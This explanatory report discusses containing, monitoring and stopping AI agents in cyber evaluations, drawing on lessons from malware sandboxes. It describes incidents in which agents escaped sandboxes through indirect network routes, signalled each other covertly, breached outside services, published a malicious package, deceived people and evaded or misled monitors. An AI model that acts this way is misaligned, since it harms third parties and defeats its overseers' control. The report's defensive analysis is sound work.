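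OpenAI went further in October with *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes offline environments for training and evaluation. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that frontier models will no longer have internet access during training.

Two independent layers protect well against a mistake in either one, but much less against a connection that both have to permit. OpenAI says it can't yet disconnect its facilities completely, because it needs outside connections for performance measurements, logs and identity checks.

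To test how much this matters, the company built a copy of the system and gave agents full control of the host machine, along with source code, configuration files and documents about known flaws. One agent used a permitted connection to the measurement service to make that service contact an outside address. This is the same kind of route as the logging route in the example, and it appeared in a real design two months after the company had set out to remove transitive paths.

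OpenAI's exercise tested whether the outer network would hold after everything inside it had failed. Huxiu quotes a Hacker News user who complained that OpenAI had handed the agents every tool and then acted surprised. Another replied that a test of defences should favour the attacker, which fits that purpose. The result doesn't tell us how often an ordinary agent would get that far. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems it found and added monitoring for these forms of communication.

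The new design still depends on someone classifying workloads correctly. A workload that nobody recognises as high-risk, such as the spreadsheet task in May, could get permission to fetch live pages. The connections for logs and identity checks also remain, so staff have to keep looking for ways through them.

Anthropic set a simpler default for cyber evaluations in August. It allows connections only to the model's API, so the agent has no package service to take over unless somebody asks for one.

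Verification can miss a route out, depending on how evaluators do it. Trying to reach an outside address from the sandbox would have exposed the open connection at Irregular, but it would have missed the indirect route out of OpenAI's old network, where only the direct route was closed. Anthropic also allows exceptions if it and the evaluator can establish that they would reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. Monitoring is then the main defence in the tests with the most access.

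In October, Anthropic decided to cut live web access from its internal evaluations. This presumably extends a similar rule beyond cyber tests to subjects where an agent may do harm without attacking anything, just by filling in a form.

The UK AI Security Institute started from the opposite position. It announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluation activity with tighter controls on internet access in place. Evaluators who want open access for a test now have to justify it, but the announcement doesn't specify how strong the justification must be. If "a real attacker would have it" is enough, nearly every cyber test will qualify. A better rule would require evaluators to explain which sites the task needs and why saved copies won't do, even if this makes some tests less realistic.

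Some of the institute's tests will pass that stricter rule. In its account of the OpenClaw trial, the institute says many evaluations need outside services it doesn't control, because the agents have to browse documentation, work with code repositories or deal with hostile content on the web. For those tests, the safest practical choice is a gateway that allows access only to the necessary sites and blocks submissions unless the task requires them. If the agent needs an account on a site, staff should create one for that run, close it afterwards, and check that the agent hasn't left anything on the site that an agent could find in the next run. Most other tests need only a closed network of dummy targets, a fixed copy of the packages, and a harness that calls the model from outside the sandbox.

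## How should runs be monitored, stopped and reported?

A blocked connection shows that a control worked, but it is also a warning that someone needs to see. OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct connection on 9 July, but staff didn't begin the investigation that exposed the agents' escape until ten days later. If a monitor had flagged the blocked connection and someone had been required to act on it, the run might have ended that night.

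### What each source of evidence reveals

Network and host logs record connections, program starts, new accounts and changes of privilege. Equipment outside the sandbox can produce many of these records, so they don't depend on what the agent reports about its own actions. The main alerts of the summer came from logs like these. OpenAI traces its June alert to a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for ports that accept connections, and its 19 July alert to unusual requests involving identities and permissions. AISI's alert came from unusual data transfers.

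It is hard to tell from logs whether an agent's action is a legitimate part of the test. An agent in a cyber test has good reason to scan ports, and an attack on a dummy server may differ from an attack on a real one only in the address. OpenAI is adding sensors to its host machines and setting tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task should touch. An alarm from a decoy is therefore much less ambiguous than one from a port scan.

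The agent's actions, meaning its tool calls and their results, are easier to interpret because a monitor can compare them with the scope of the test. Anthropic therefore asks its partners to give the monitor that scope. But an action can look harmless by itself. At OpenAI, an agent created a folder on a package server and used the folder's name as a message to another agent.

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text in which it works through a problem before it acts, so it can show a plan before the agent carries out any of it. OpenAI found that its agents were very explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders. But the text is an incomplete record of how the model reached its decision, and it can mislead a monitor, as Claude's did in the PyPI incident. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports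 research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

A developer can also spoil this evidence by accident. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic found that it had unintentionally done this in a fraction of its training runs, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to fix the problem. When it later added a monitor to those environments, it adapted the monitor's design to avoid teaching the model to evade it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that developers might forgo a change that slightly improves capability if it would make the model's reasoning much harder to read.

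### Reviewing, alerting and blocking

Reviewing transcripts after a run can't prevent harm, but the reviewer knows how the run ended and can compare it with other runs. Comparing runs helps with something like OpenAI's message board, which no single transcript fully shows. Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

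Sampling transcripts works badly when incidents are rare. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006. If a reviewer had read a random tenth of the transcripts, the chance of missing all six would have been about 0.9^6, or 53%. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, which reading a sample could not confirm or rule out.

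An alert during a run lets a person step in, but false alarms can use up their attention. Suppose a monitor catches all six bad runs and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It then raises 141 false alarms, and only about one alert in 25 is real. People who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss real alerts. Similarly, Anthropic found that human reviewers in its training work dismissed some correct warnings about flawed environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer.

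A blocking monitor checks each action before the sandbox executes it. When the harness runs outside the sandbox, it is a good place for this check because every tool call already passes through it. Blocking can prevent harm that an alert would only report. But the monitor can't use later actions as evidence, and small error rates add up over a long run. If a monitor wrongly blocks 1 action in 10,000 and ends the run each time, it will cut short about 5% of harmless 500-action runs.

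These methods work best together. Blocking suits actions that are plainly forbidden, such as connecting to an outside address in a test that allows no outside connections. Ambiguous behaviour should trigger an alert for a person to review, and an automated reviewer should check every high-risk transcript after the run.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI have added

Anthropic built a classifier to detect aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape it and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person, so stopping the run doesn't depend on how quickly that person responds. Anthropic has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

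OpenAI's design relies more on people. Its monitors check the available reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity, and OpenAI aims to extend them to every workload in which a model has tools. It also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Responders can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause it if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent could keep working for an hour if both periods run their full length.

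Based on a retrospective test, OpenAI claims that this system would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it ran the test, and it acknowledges that this hindsight made it better at finding this type of behaviour. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a new method or how many false alarms staff would also have had to check that week.

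The UK AI Security Institute made real-time monitoring a condition of restarting its highest-risk cyber tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes the model-based approach the institute studies, in which one language model reviews another's actions, reasoning or both, alongside ordinary security and network monitoring.

### Who may stop a run?

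OpenAI's new rule reverses the burden of proof its responders applied in June, when they let the run continue. Anyone who wants a run to continue must now show that the alarm was false. OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause activity, isolate systems, approve a restart and coordinate notices to affected parties.

Johnson reports that the US guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. That makes sense for restarting, but waiting for an executive delays an urgent stop, so the engineer on call should be able to stop a run alone. A mistaken stop usually wastes some computing time and means repeating a test, while a mistaken decision to continue may compromise a third party's server.

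Someone also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers a page. Anthropic's classifier acts without a human reply. In August, OpenAI was still working on a system to terminate evaluations when paged staff fail to respond. Without one, the agent keeps running after an unanswered page. Runs should also stop by default if the monitor crashes. METR already applies this principle to its virtual machines, which halt when they lose a record of a program start.

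The off switch has to be outside the agent's reach. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's cloud clusters, so responders could not safely assume that a control inside that cluster would work. The gateway that relays calls to the model is a better place for the switch, because an agent can't choose its next action without a reply from the model. Cutting off replies doesn't stop programs that are already running, so responders also need to cut the network connection and suspend the machines. OpenAI's agents, for example, had left a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds.

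Staff who stop runs also need to know everything that is running. OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test entirely on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down. On 29 July they shut down another version of the model they had missed. OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task.

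### Keeping the evidence

Responders should suspend and copy a suspicious machine before they rebuild it. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an account the agents used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and this match helped both companies realise they were probably investigating the same attack. Without the files, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn who the victim was.

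A useful record includes the prompt and scope, the model version, the transcript, the network and host logs, and what the monitor flagged. It should also show who saw each alert and what they decided, since the most puzzling event at OpenAI was a human decision. The agent must not be able to edit or delete the stored copy.

*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) describes a Justice Department memo of 3 December that directs US prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what an AI system did and of the human instructions, warnings and decisions around it. The memo singles out zero data retention, an arrangement in which a model provider doesn't store prompts and outputs. The memo creates no new legal duty and doesn't prescribe how to keep records. An outside evaluator with a zero data retention arrangement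 would still be wise to keep its own full log, because the provider may have no records to compare it with.

NIST lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas that need further work. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August, so a 90-day deletion rule would have destroyed the transcripts. A year seems a reasonable minimum for keeping evidence from high-risk runs, with restricted access because the transcripts may themselves be hazardous.

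### When may testing resume, and who should know?

The only recovery practice in the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. Repairing the flaw the agents used is only part of this. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package service's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Recovery therefore has to include removing what agents left behind and replacing every key they may have seen.

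OpenAI now approves restarts one workload at a time, with restrictions on the environment, network and prompts, as well as monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber tests. Anthropic kept some high-risk training environments closed until staff could review them by hand. AISI publicly committed to its changes before making them. Stating the conditions in advance makes it harder to relax them quietly when a deadline approaches.

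The US reporting stage lists affected parties ahead of the government and the public. That order makes sense, because affected parties may still be able to revoke credentials or take a system offline. An operator doesn't have to prove responsibility before making contact. OpenAI approached Hugging Face about the credentials it had found before establishing that its agents were probably behind the breach.

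Suppliers may be affected parties too. OpenAI reported the first flaw in the package service to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July because other customers could have been running the same software. The US agencies also recommend drills that cover reporting as well as detection and recovery. A drill can reveal a missing contact or an unclear decision before a real victim needs to be notified.

### Are models becoming too hard to monitor?

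*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind AI capabilities. There is good evidence for this. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might erode. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported from the institute's own tests that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

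Newer models can solve much harder problems without writing out their working, so a monitor has less reasoning to read. They are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. In simulated escape attempts where the monitor saw only the agent's actions, recent models escaped undetected considerably more often than earlier ones. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is better at avoiding monitoring than its predecessors.

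The escape results need some care. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese account of the findings, reports that the largest increase came in the weakest simulated sandbox, with a pre-release model running without safeguards. That model refused most of the time, and the published rate excludes those refusals. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Jordan Taylor, an author of both AISI reports, has similarly said, as a personal view, that models that deliberately misbehave can usually be caught today, but that catching them may get harder.

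Evaluators don't always have enough independent layers of security to make up for a monitor that fails. In principle, an agent that fools a monitor still has to get past the sandbox and the network controls. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson takes the US guidance to caution against relying solely on AI monitors, although the passage he quotes is about using both people and AI systems to attack the controls.

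The decline in how well agents can be monitored matters most where a monitor replaces a closed network, as in the exceptions to Anthropic's ban on internet access. If the decline continues, fewer tests should qualify for an exception.

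## Does strict containment distort what the test measures?

An evaluator who can't get an exception has to run the test without the internet, and may reasonably worry that the score will come out too low. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* defends controlled internet access on these grounds, calling it "at times critical for realistic evaluations". AISI gave similar reasons for the open access in its July test. The argument has three premises:

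1. Real attackers have the internet and ordinary tools.
2. A test without them may understate what a model can do.
3. An understated result may lead a developer to release the model without adequate safeguards.

All three are plausible, and together they are a good reason to give an agent whatever an attacker would use. But they justify a live connection only if staff can't supply those things another way.

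### Does a closed test understate ability?

The first premise is true, but attackers use the internet for several purposes. They download tools, read documentation, study their targets and contact people. Staff can save the tools and documentation before the test, but a stranger's reply to a message is much harder to prepare in advance.

The evidence for the second premise is mostly indirect. Neither Irregular's account nor AISI's incident report compares scores on the same task with and without internet access. The closest evidence is AISI's finding that raising limits on computing power changes both the measured capability of agents and how fast the frontier appears to move. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that lower-budget tests can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model. So restrictions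 can lower a score, but extra computing power helps with nearly any hard task, while internet access helps only if the agent lacks something it could find there.

Open access can distort a score too. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic. The time an agent spends deceiving a software maintainer doesn't show how well it can attack the range. The real website that models attacked from Irregular's test was also a poor substitute for the intended target. Irregular says the site lacked several common security practices and that most frontier models could easily exploit it. An agent with live web access might also find a published solution, which would make its score too high.

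The third premise matters most when a model's score is close to the threshold for a decision. Suppose a developer adds stronger safeguards to any model that completes a range in at least 20% of runs. Live access can't change the decision for a model that scores 35% offline, but it might for one that scores 15%. Evaluators can therefore test offline first and consider live access only for models that fall a little short. Even then, the developer could add the safeguards instead, which would inconvenience some legitimate users but wouldn't put other people's servers at risk.

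### Which tasks need live access?

ExploitGym, the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped, is one task that doesn't need internet access. The newsletter attacksurfaceai explains that such benchmarks supply the model with its inputs and a simulated target, and are designed to run offline.

Cyber ranges need more material, but evaluators can put most of it inside the range. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved beyond public capture-the-flag challenges because they were too simple and unrealistic and poorly represented defenders watching the network. The institute built ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools, none of which inherently requires a connection to the outside world.

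A rough division would look like this:

| Task | What the agent needs | Can staff supply it inside the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit a flaw in supplied software | The software and a target | Yes |
| Attack a simulated company | Tools, packages and documentation | Yes, from saved copies |
| Attack through a software supplier | A package registry and users who install from it | Yes, with a dummy registry and scripted users |
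| Research a real organisation | Current web pages | Partly, since a copy lacks whatever staff didn't save |
| Deceive or persuade people | People who respond | Partly, with volunteers or simulated people |
| Use an online service that changes constantly | The service | Often not |

The third row would have covered the PyPI incident. Claude had found a document telling a fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist, so it published a malicious package under that name. Anthropic isn't sure whether this was an intended solution but considers it plausible. A dummy registry inside the range would have let Claude try the attack without releasing anything to the public. It would also have been a better test, because the evaluator could have seen whether the attack worked on the fictional company.

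### Was AISI's open-internet test reasonable?

*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers thought the agents obviously shouldn't have had open access, particularly after OpenAI's incident. As the title indicates, the security expert Bruce Schneier praised the evaluation. AISI released some of its prompts, which makes its choices easier for outsiders to judge.

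Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He thought AISI was right to disclose the incident, but that monitoring built for the test should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin said more bluntly that "you just don't test without monitoring."

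Open access was common practice among evaluators, so Hobbhahn's defence is fair for AISI's original design, which was meant for weaker models. It is harder to accept for the late July runs, which came after OpenAI's disclosure and AISI's own report of widespread cheating.

His condition about monitoring is also harder to meet than it sounds. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate attacks in a cyber test as problems, and open access adds legitimate outside connections that the monitor has to tell apart from attacks on third parties.

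Another point in favour of AISI's test is that it revealed worse behaviour from Mythos 5 than Anthropic's pre-release checks had led it to expect. But AISI was trying to measure hacking ability, and it learned that the model was willing to deceive people because it had exposed real people to the model. Anthropic has since reproduced much of the behaviour on a simulated internet. Evaluators may not have known to look for this behaviour before July, but they can now do so without involving the public.

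### Tasks with no permitted solution

A task that an agent can't solve as intended makes a test both less safe and less accurate. The agent may look for a solution outside the task's scope. If it fails, the evaluator may record a lack of ability when the problem was a broken test. If it finds a solution there, the evaluator may record a skill that the task wasn't meant to measure.

Two of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 began after Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target. In the January incident, the model tried to abort when it found its target was no longer accessible, then tried seven more times later in the run. In another 2026 incident, at AISI, a misconfigured prompt in some runs led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the scope.

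AISI found that agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks don't explain all of this behaviour. Anthropic later built simulated tasks whose only solution lay out of scope and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. They also come only from impossible tasks, so they don't show how much the impossibility itself contributed. Still, the models differ enough that fixing the task is only part of the remedy.

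AISI is adding checks that agents can solve its tasks by the intended route, similar to those Anthropic asks of its partners. A good check would run a known solution from the agent's starting point, with only the agent's permissions and tools. It should also confirm during the run that the target is still working, since the January target became inaccessible. Some research tasks have no known solution, so the agent needs a way to report that it is stuck and end the run. Preferably, all tasks would have this option, and the evaluator should score its use separately from an ordinary failure.

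### "You do not have" and "you should not"

If a prompt states "You do not have internet access", as Anthropic's in effect did, an agent that gets a response from a website can conclude either that the prompt is wrong or that the website is part of the simulation. The prompt is evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic now recommends the wording "You should not access the internet", which forbids the connection under either explanation.

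A false statement in the prompt can excuse an agent's initial mistake, but the excuse weakens as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose an agent trusts its prompt enough to put the chance that it is on the real internet at 5%. If it then sees a sign that is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the chance should rise to about 17%. A second independent sign of the same strength should raise it to 46%, and a third to 77%. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in the PyPI run without settling on the view that the internet was real.

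To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the run. This shows that the outputs contained recognisable evidence, but the copies had seen none of the earlier context, so the gap may reflect the false statement as well as the model's own bias.

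Explicit prohibitions also matter when the agent knows that a target is real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. Irregular says the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Anthropic says none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both can be true, because instructions can give a target's address without saying that other systems are off limits.

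A clear instruction can become less effective during a long run. In replays of the PyPI incident, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. An instruction at the top of a prompt may therefore have little effect hundreds of actions later. The harness could repeat the instruction, but the network still has to be closed for runs in which the agent ignores it.

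### When the agent thinks nothing is real

Models often attack more readily when they think they are in a simulation. In Anthropic's simulated replications, Mythos 5 never took a severely harmful action while stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided the people were bots or actors. The newer models also did severe harm only when they said the environment was fake.

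An artificial environment encourages a model to believe it is in a simulation. For example, messages from supposed colleagues may read as if a language model wrote them, and in Anthropic's replications a language model did write them. A model that concludes it is being simulated is correct, and its harmless attack on a fake server may not predict how it would treat a real one.

Artificiality is a serious problem for tests of a model's willingness to do harm. It matters less for tests of ability, where the evaluator wants the agent to attack the target and the agent may try harder if it believes nobody will get hurt. A model might also do badly on purpose because it recognises a test, so the effect could go either way. The case for live access is usually about ability, so this objection does little to support it.

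Live internet access doesn't reliably stop a model from believing it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 was on the real internet when it described its surroundings as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". It took genuine security certificates and the date, 2026, as signs that the environment was staged. When researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of the continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so.

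Researchers disagree about how much weight to give a model's stated belief that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a test. Anthropic is more cautious about generalising from simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a related disagreement over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested.

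Järviniemi and colleagues' rule seems right for deciding whether to worry about a model. It is less useful for estimating how often the model would cause harm in public use, because a fake environment may raise the measured rate and a recognisable test may lower it.

Strict containment can even make it safer to use realistic details in a test. If a test is connected to the internet, the evaluator has to avoid naming a fictional company after a real one. Irregular checked for this and still missed a little-known domain. It now recommends checking again before each run because people keep registering new domains. A web address ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, would avoid the problem but reveal to the agent that it is in a test. On a properly closed network, the evaluator can use an ordinary-looking name because the agent can't reach a real company that shares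 it.

### What stricter rules cost

AISI needed about two months after its pause before it could resume most evaluation activity. Anthropic resumed external cyber tests in under six weeks, but it also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Much of this lost time went to fixing weak set-ups in a hurry, which evaluators who start with better ones shouldn't have to do.

Strict containment also adds preparation time before every run. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to test a model before release, during which it runs at least thousands of simulations, usually on more than one model. An automated check of the network and the known solutions could fit into that schedule. Building a new offline service or reviewing every environment by hand probably couldn't, so evaluators have to do that work before the model arrives, and developers may have to allow more time for testing.

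Small evaluators will find this hardest because they may have good ideas for tests but no staff to maintain a dummy registry or a current copy of the web. If they drop out, developers will lose some of the variety and independence that outside testers provide. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses requests for internet access and reduced safeguards, while aiming to preserve rigorous independent evaluation. Shared ranges and ready-made offline services would help more than looser rules, since the danger to the public doesn't depend on the evaluator's size.

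AISI's experience suggests that evaluators have options between open internet access and a fully offline test. It stopped allowing open internet access by default in its cyber ranges but did not move every test offline. In August, AISI said it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It set out to add them to the ranges while trying to keep as much realism as possible, and to redesign the tests on the assumption that an agent may exceed its remit.

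Strict containment would probably make new scores harder to compare with old ones. If a new model scores lower on a rebuilt range than an older model did with open access, the new model may be weaker or the test may be harder. AISI could separate these effects by also running the older model on the rebuilt range. The change in that model's score would show how much internet access had helped it, a measurement that the argument for open access has lacked.

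## What can malware-analysis laboratories teach?

Malware analysts have been weighing realism against containment for about twenty years. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes the dilemma. If malware has full internet access, it will probably work as its author intended, which may include sending spam and attacking strangers. If the analyst isolates it completely, it will almost surely fail, because it can't contact its operator for orders. Analysts responded by building laboratories between these extremes, and evaluators can borrow a good deal from them.

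### How analysts run hostile software

Malware analysts run samples on a disposable virtual machine. They set up the machine once, save a clean snapshot, and restore it for each new analysis. CAPE, an open-source malware sandbox, starts every analysis in a fresh virtual machine and keeps its management software on a separate host. CAPE's *Saving the Virtual Machine* explains that, in one type of set-up, resetting the disk prevents a sample from permanently changing the machine.

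Malware-analysis laboratories keep their virtual machines on a separate network. In *Building artifact handling and analysis environment toolset* (2014), a training exercise from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, students route all traffic from the analysis machines through one gateway. Kaspersky's *Configuring a network interface to be used by virtual machines* (2022) requires the malware samples' traffic and the management traffic to use subnets that don't overlap.

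If the sample looks up a website's address, requests a page or sends an email, simulated internet services on a machine inside the laboratory reply. Sikorski and Honig (2012), in *Practical Malware Analysis*, recommend INetSim, a free program that imitates web, file-transfer, chat and mail servers, among others. Netresec's *Installing a Fake Internet with INetSim and PolarProxy* says that working offline is the safest way to protect other machines, but that most laboratories need a "fake Internet" because they want to study the sample's traffic. The imitation isn't perfect, but Kaspersky uses it to compensate for the lower detection rate of a sandbox without internet access.

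Analysts open a real outside connection only when a study needs one. CAPE and Cuckoo, the older tool from which it derives, both let them choose a network route for each analysis. Cuckoo's documentation, *Per-Analysis Network Routing*, describes how they can block all outside traffic, send it to INetSim, pass it through a private relay, or allow full internet access, which Cuckoo's developers call the "dirty line".

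Cuckoo's default route, "none", leaves the host's existing rules unchanged, so the sample has full internet access if those rules forward its traffic there. The option that reliably blocks the traffic is "drop". The name "none" is easy to misread as meaning that the sample has no network access, and an evaluator could make a similar mistake with Inspect's custom network settings.

### Deciding one connection at a time

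GQ is a "farm" of deliberately infected machines that Kreibich and colleagues had run for six years when they described it. Each machine has its own virtual network, and everything it sends outside passes through a central gateway. The gateway refers each new connection to a separate containment server, which returns one or more of six verdicts. The last column below lists how an evaluator could use each verdict with an agent.

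| Verdict | What happens to the connection | Possible use in an agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | It goes through unchanged | A call to the model from an agent program inside the sandbox |
| Rate-limit | It goes through slowly | Reading an approved documentation site |
| Drop | It goes nowhere | Any request that the test doesn't need |
| Redirect | It goes to a different target | An upload to a public package registry goes to a dummy one |
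| Reflect | It goes to a server in the laboratory that accepts the traffic | An email to a stranger goes to a fake mail server |
| Rewrite | The containment server changes its contents on the way | A proxy replaces a placeholder key with the real one |

In GQ's first version, the containment rules were part of the gateway's code, so the researchers had to take the system down to change them. Moving the rules to a separate server let them adjust one experiment while the others kept running. Each policy is now a short program that starts by denying everything and then adds specific exceptions. A colleague can read it and see what the researchers meant to allow, which is much harder when the rules are only settings spread across several machines.

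To write a policy for a new sample, the researchers first send all its traffic to a sink server, which accepts anything but gives no meaningful reply. They then permit only the requests that seem to fetch orders from the operator. For example, they might allow web requests that follow one address pattern instead of all web traffic. They rerun the sample and repeat the process until it can reach its operator but can't attack anyone. In one report, a machine infected with the spam program Grum made 682 connections to its operator's server, while its 144,997 attempts to send mail went to a fake mail server. The sample kept trying to send spam even though only about 0.5% of its connections left the laboratory.

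Denying everything by default also protected people from an attack the researchers hadn't predicted. In 2008 they were running relay machines for Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers controlled by a criminal). That June, the sink server began receiving file-transfer requests because an operator was trying to use the relays to insert malicious code into websites. Articles at the time often said that Storm's relays didn't attack anyone themselves, and a looser policy based on those articles would have let the attack through. AISI's July test relied on a similar expectation about how its agents would behave.

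Even a narrow exception to containment can have surprising results. In 2009 a spam program called Waledac stopped working when the laboratory's fake mail server didn't greet it as Google's server would. The researchers let the program send one harmless test message to the real server. Google recognised the program's unusual greeting and reported the laboratory's address, which ended up on a public blocklist. After that, the researchers stopped allowing even harmless test messages.

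Their next solution was a fake mail server that contacted the real one, copied its greeting and repeated it to the malware. This worked for spam programs, but in an agent test it would give a simulated service its own outside connection, which could create a transitive path. An evaluator should instead record the greeting beforehand and serve the copy.

### Harm to strangers as a research-ethics question

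Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, in *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, treat safety as a requirement for good research, along with correct data, realism and transparency. At a minimum, they want researchers to redirect spam and attempts to infect other machines, and to detect and suppress attacks that flood a target with traffic. They also ask researchers to describe their containment policy, discuss how it may have affected their results and, ideally, report any breaches.

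They argue that internet access makes malware experiments significantly more realistic, much as Irregular argues for agent tests, and they don't advocate full isolation. But they expect anyone who allows internet access to have a containment policy and to publish it.

Few researchers had done so. Rossow and colleagues surveyed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 and judged containment relevant to 28 of them. Twenty of the 28 papers didn't mention it, six reported using it, and two stated that their authors had deliberately gone without. Papers at the leading security conferences did little better, with three out of 11 reporting containment. Some of the silent researchers may have had good containment and left it out, perhaps because of page limits. (Kreibich and his GQ co-author Vern Paxson also worked on the survey, so two of the people counting the omissions had a remedy to recommend.)

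Some researchers had given up valuable work over the same concern. Kreibich and colleagues recount that the designers of Botlab, a platform for studying spam botnets, stopped analysing new samples. They feared that even a harmless-looking message from their laboratory could cause infected machines elsewhere to send harmful traffic. The companies and testers in the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization have also agreed that "Testing must not endanger the public," the first principle in the organization's *Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018). Another principle requires testers to have an active contact point, which would also help someone who suspects that an AI test has reached their systems.

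Guidelines don't seem to have fixed the poor reporting. More than a decade after the survey, *SoK*, by Alrawi, Wong and colleagues, reviewed 84 papers that used malware sandboxes. It found that most of the literature still left out so much about the set-up that other researchers probably couldn't reproduce the results. This finding concerns sandbox descriptions in general, not containment specifically, but outsiders can't judge whether a set-up is safe without an adequate description of it.

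AI evaluators could avoid this with little effort by publishing a short containment statement with every result. The statement would describe what the agent could reach, which services were simulated, whether anything got out, and how the restrictions may have affected the score. Readers need most of this information anyway to interpret the score. An evaluator may have to withhold details that would help attackers, but "the agent could reach a package mirror and nothing else" would reveal little of use to them.

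### Where the comparison breaks down

GQ's designers assumed that malware couldn't break out of its virtual machine. That was a common assumption in 2011, but the Trail of Bits trial shows that it is unsafe for the most capable cyber models. GQ also had no way to verify that its policies worked as intended, a deficiency its designers acknowledge. An evaluator can therefore copy GQ's network controls but will need stronger isolation and separate checks that the controls work.

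A malware sample is mostly fixed code. If a connection fails, the sample does what its author programmed, such as trying another address or giving up. An operator can change its behaviour by sending new orders, as happened with Storm, but has a whole botnet to run and little reason to study one laboratory's firewall. An AI agent that meets an obstacle can examine it, write new code and try again.

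This weakens GQ's method of building a policy from observed behaviour. A spam program that uses a permitted connection only to fetch instructions will probably keep doing so, but an agent might use the same connection for something else once its first plan fails. Evaluators therefore have to judge an exception by everything it would allow, including uses no agent has yet tried.

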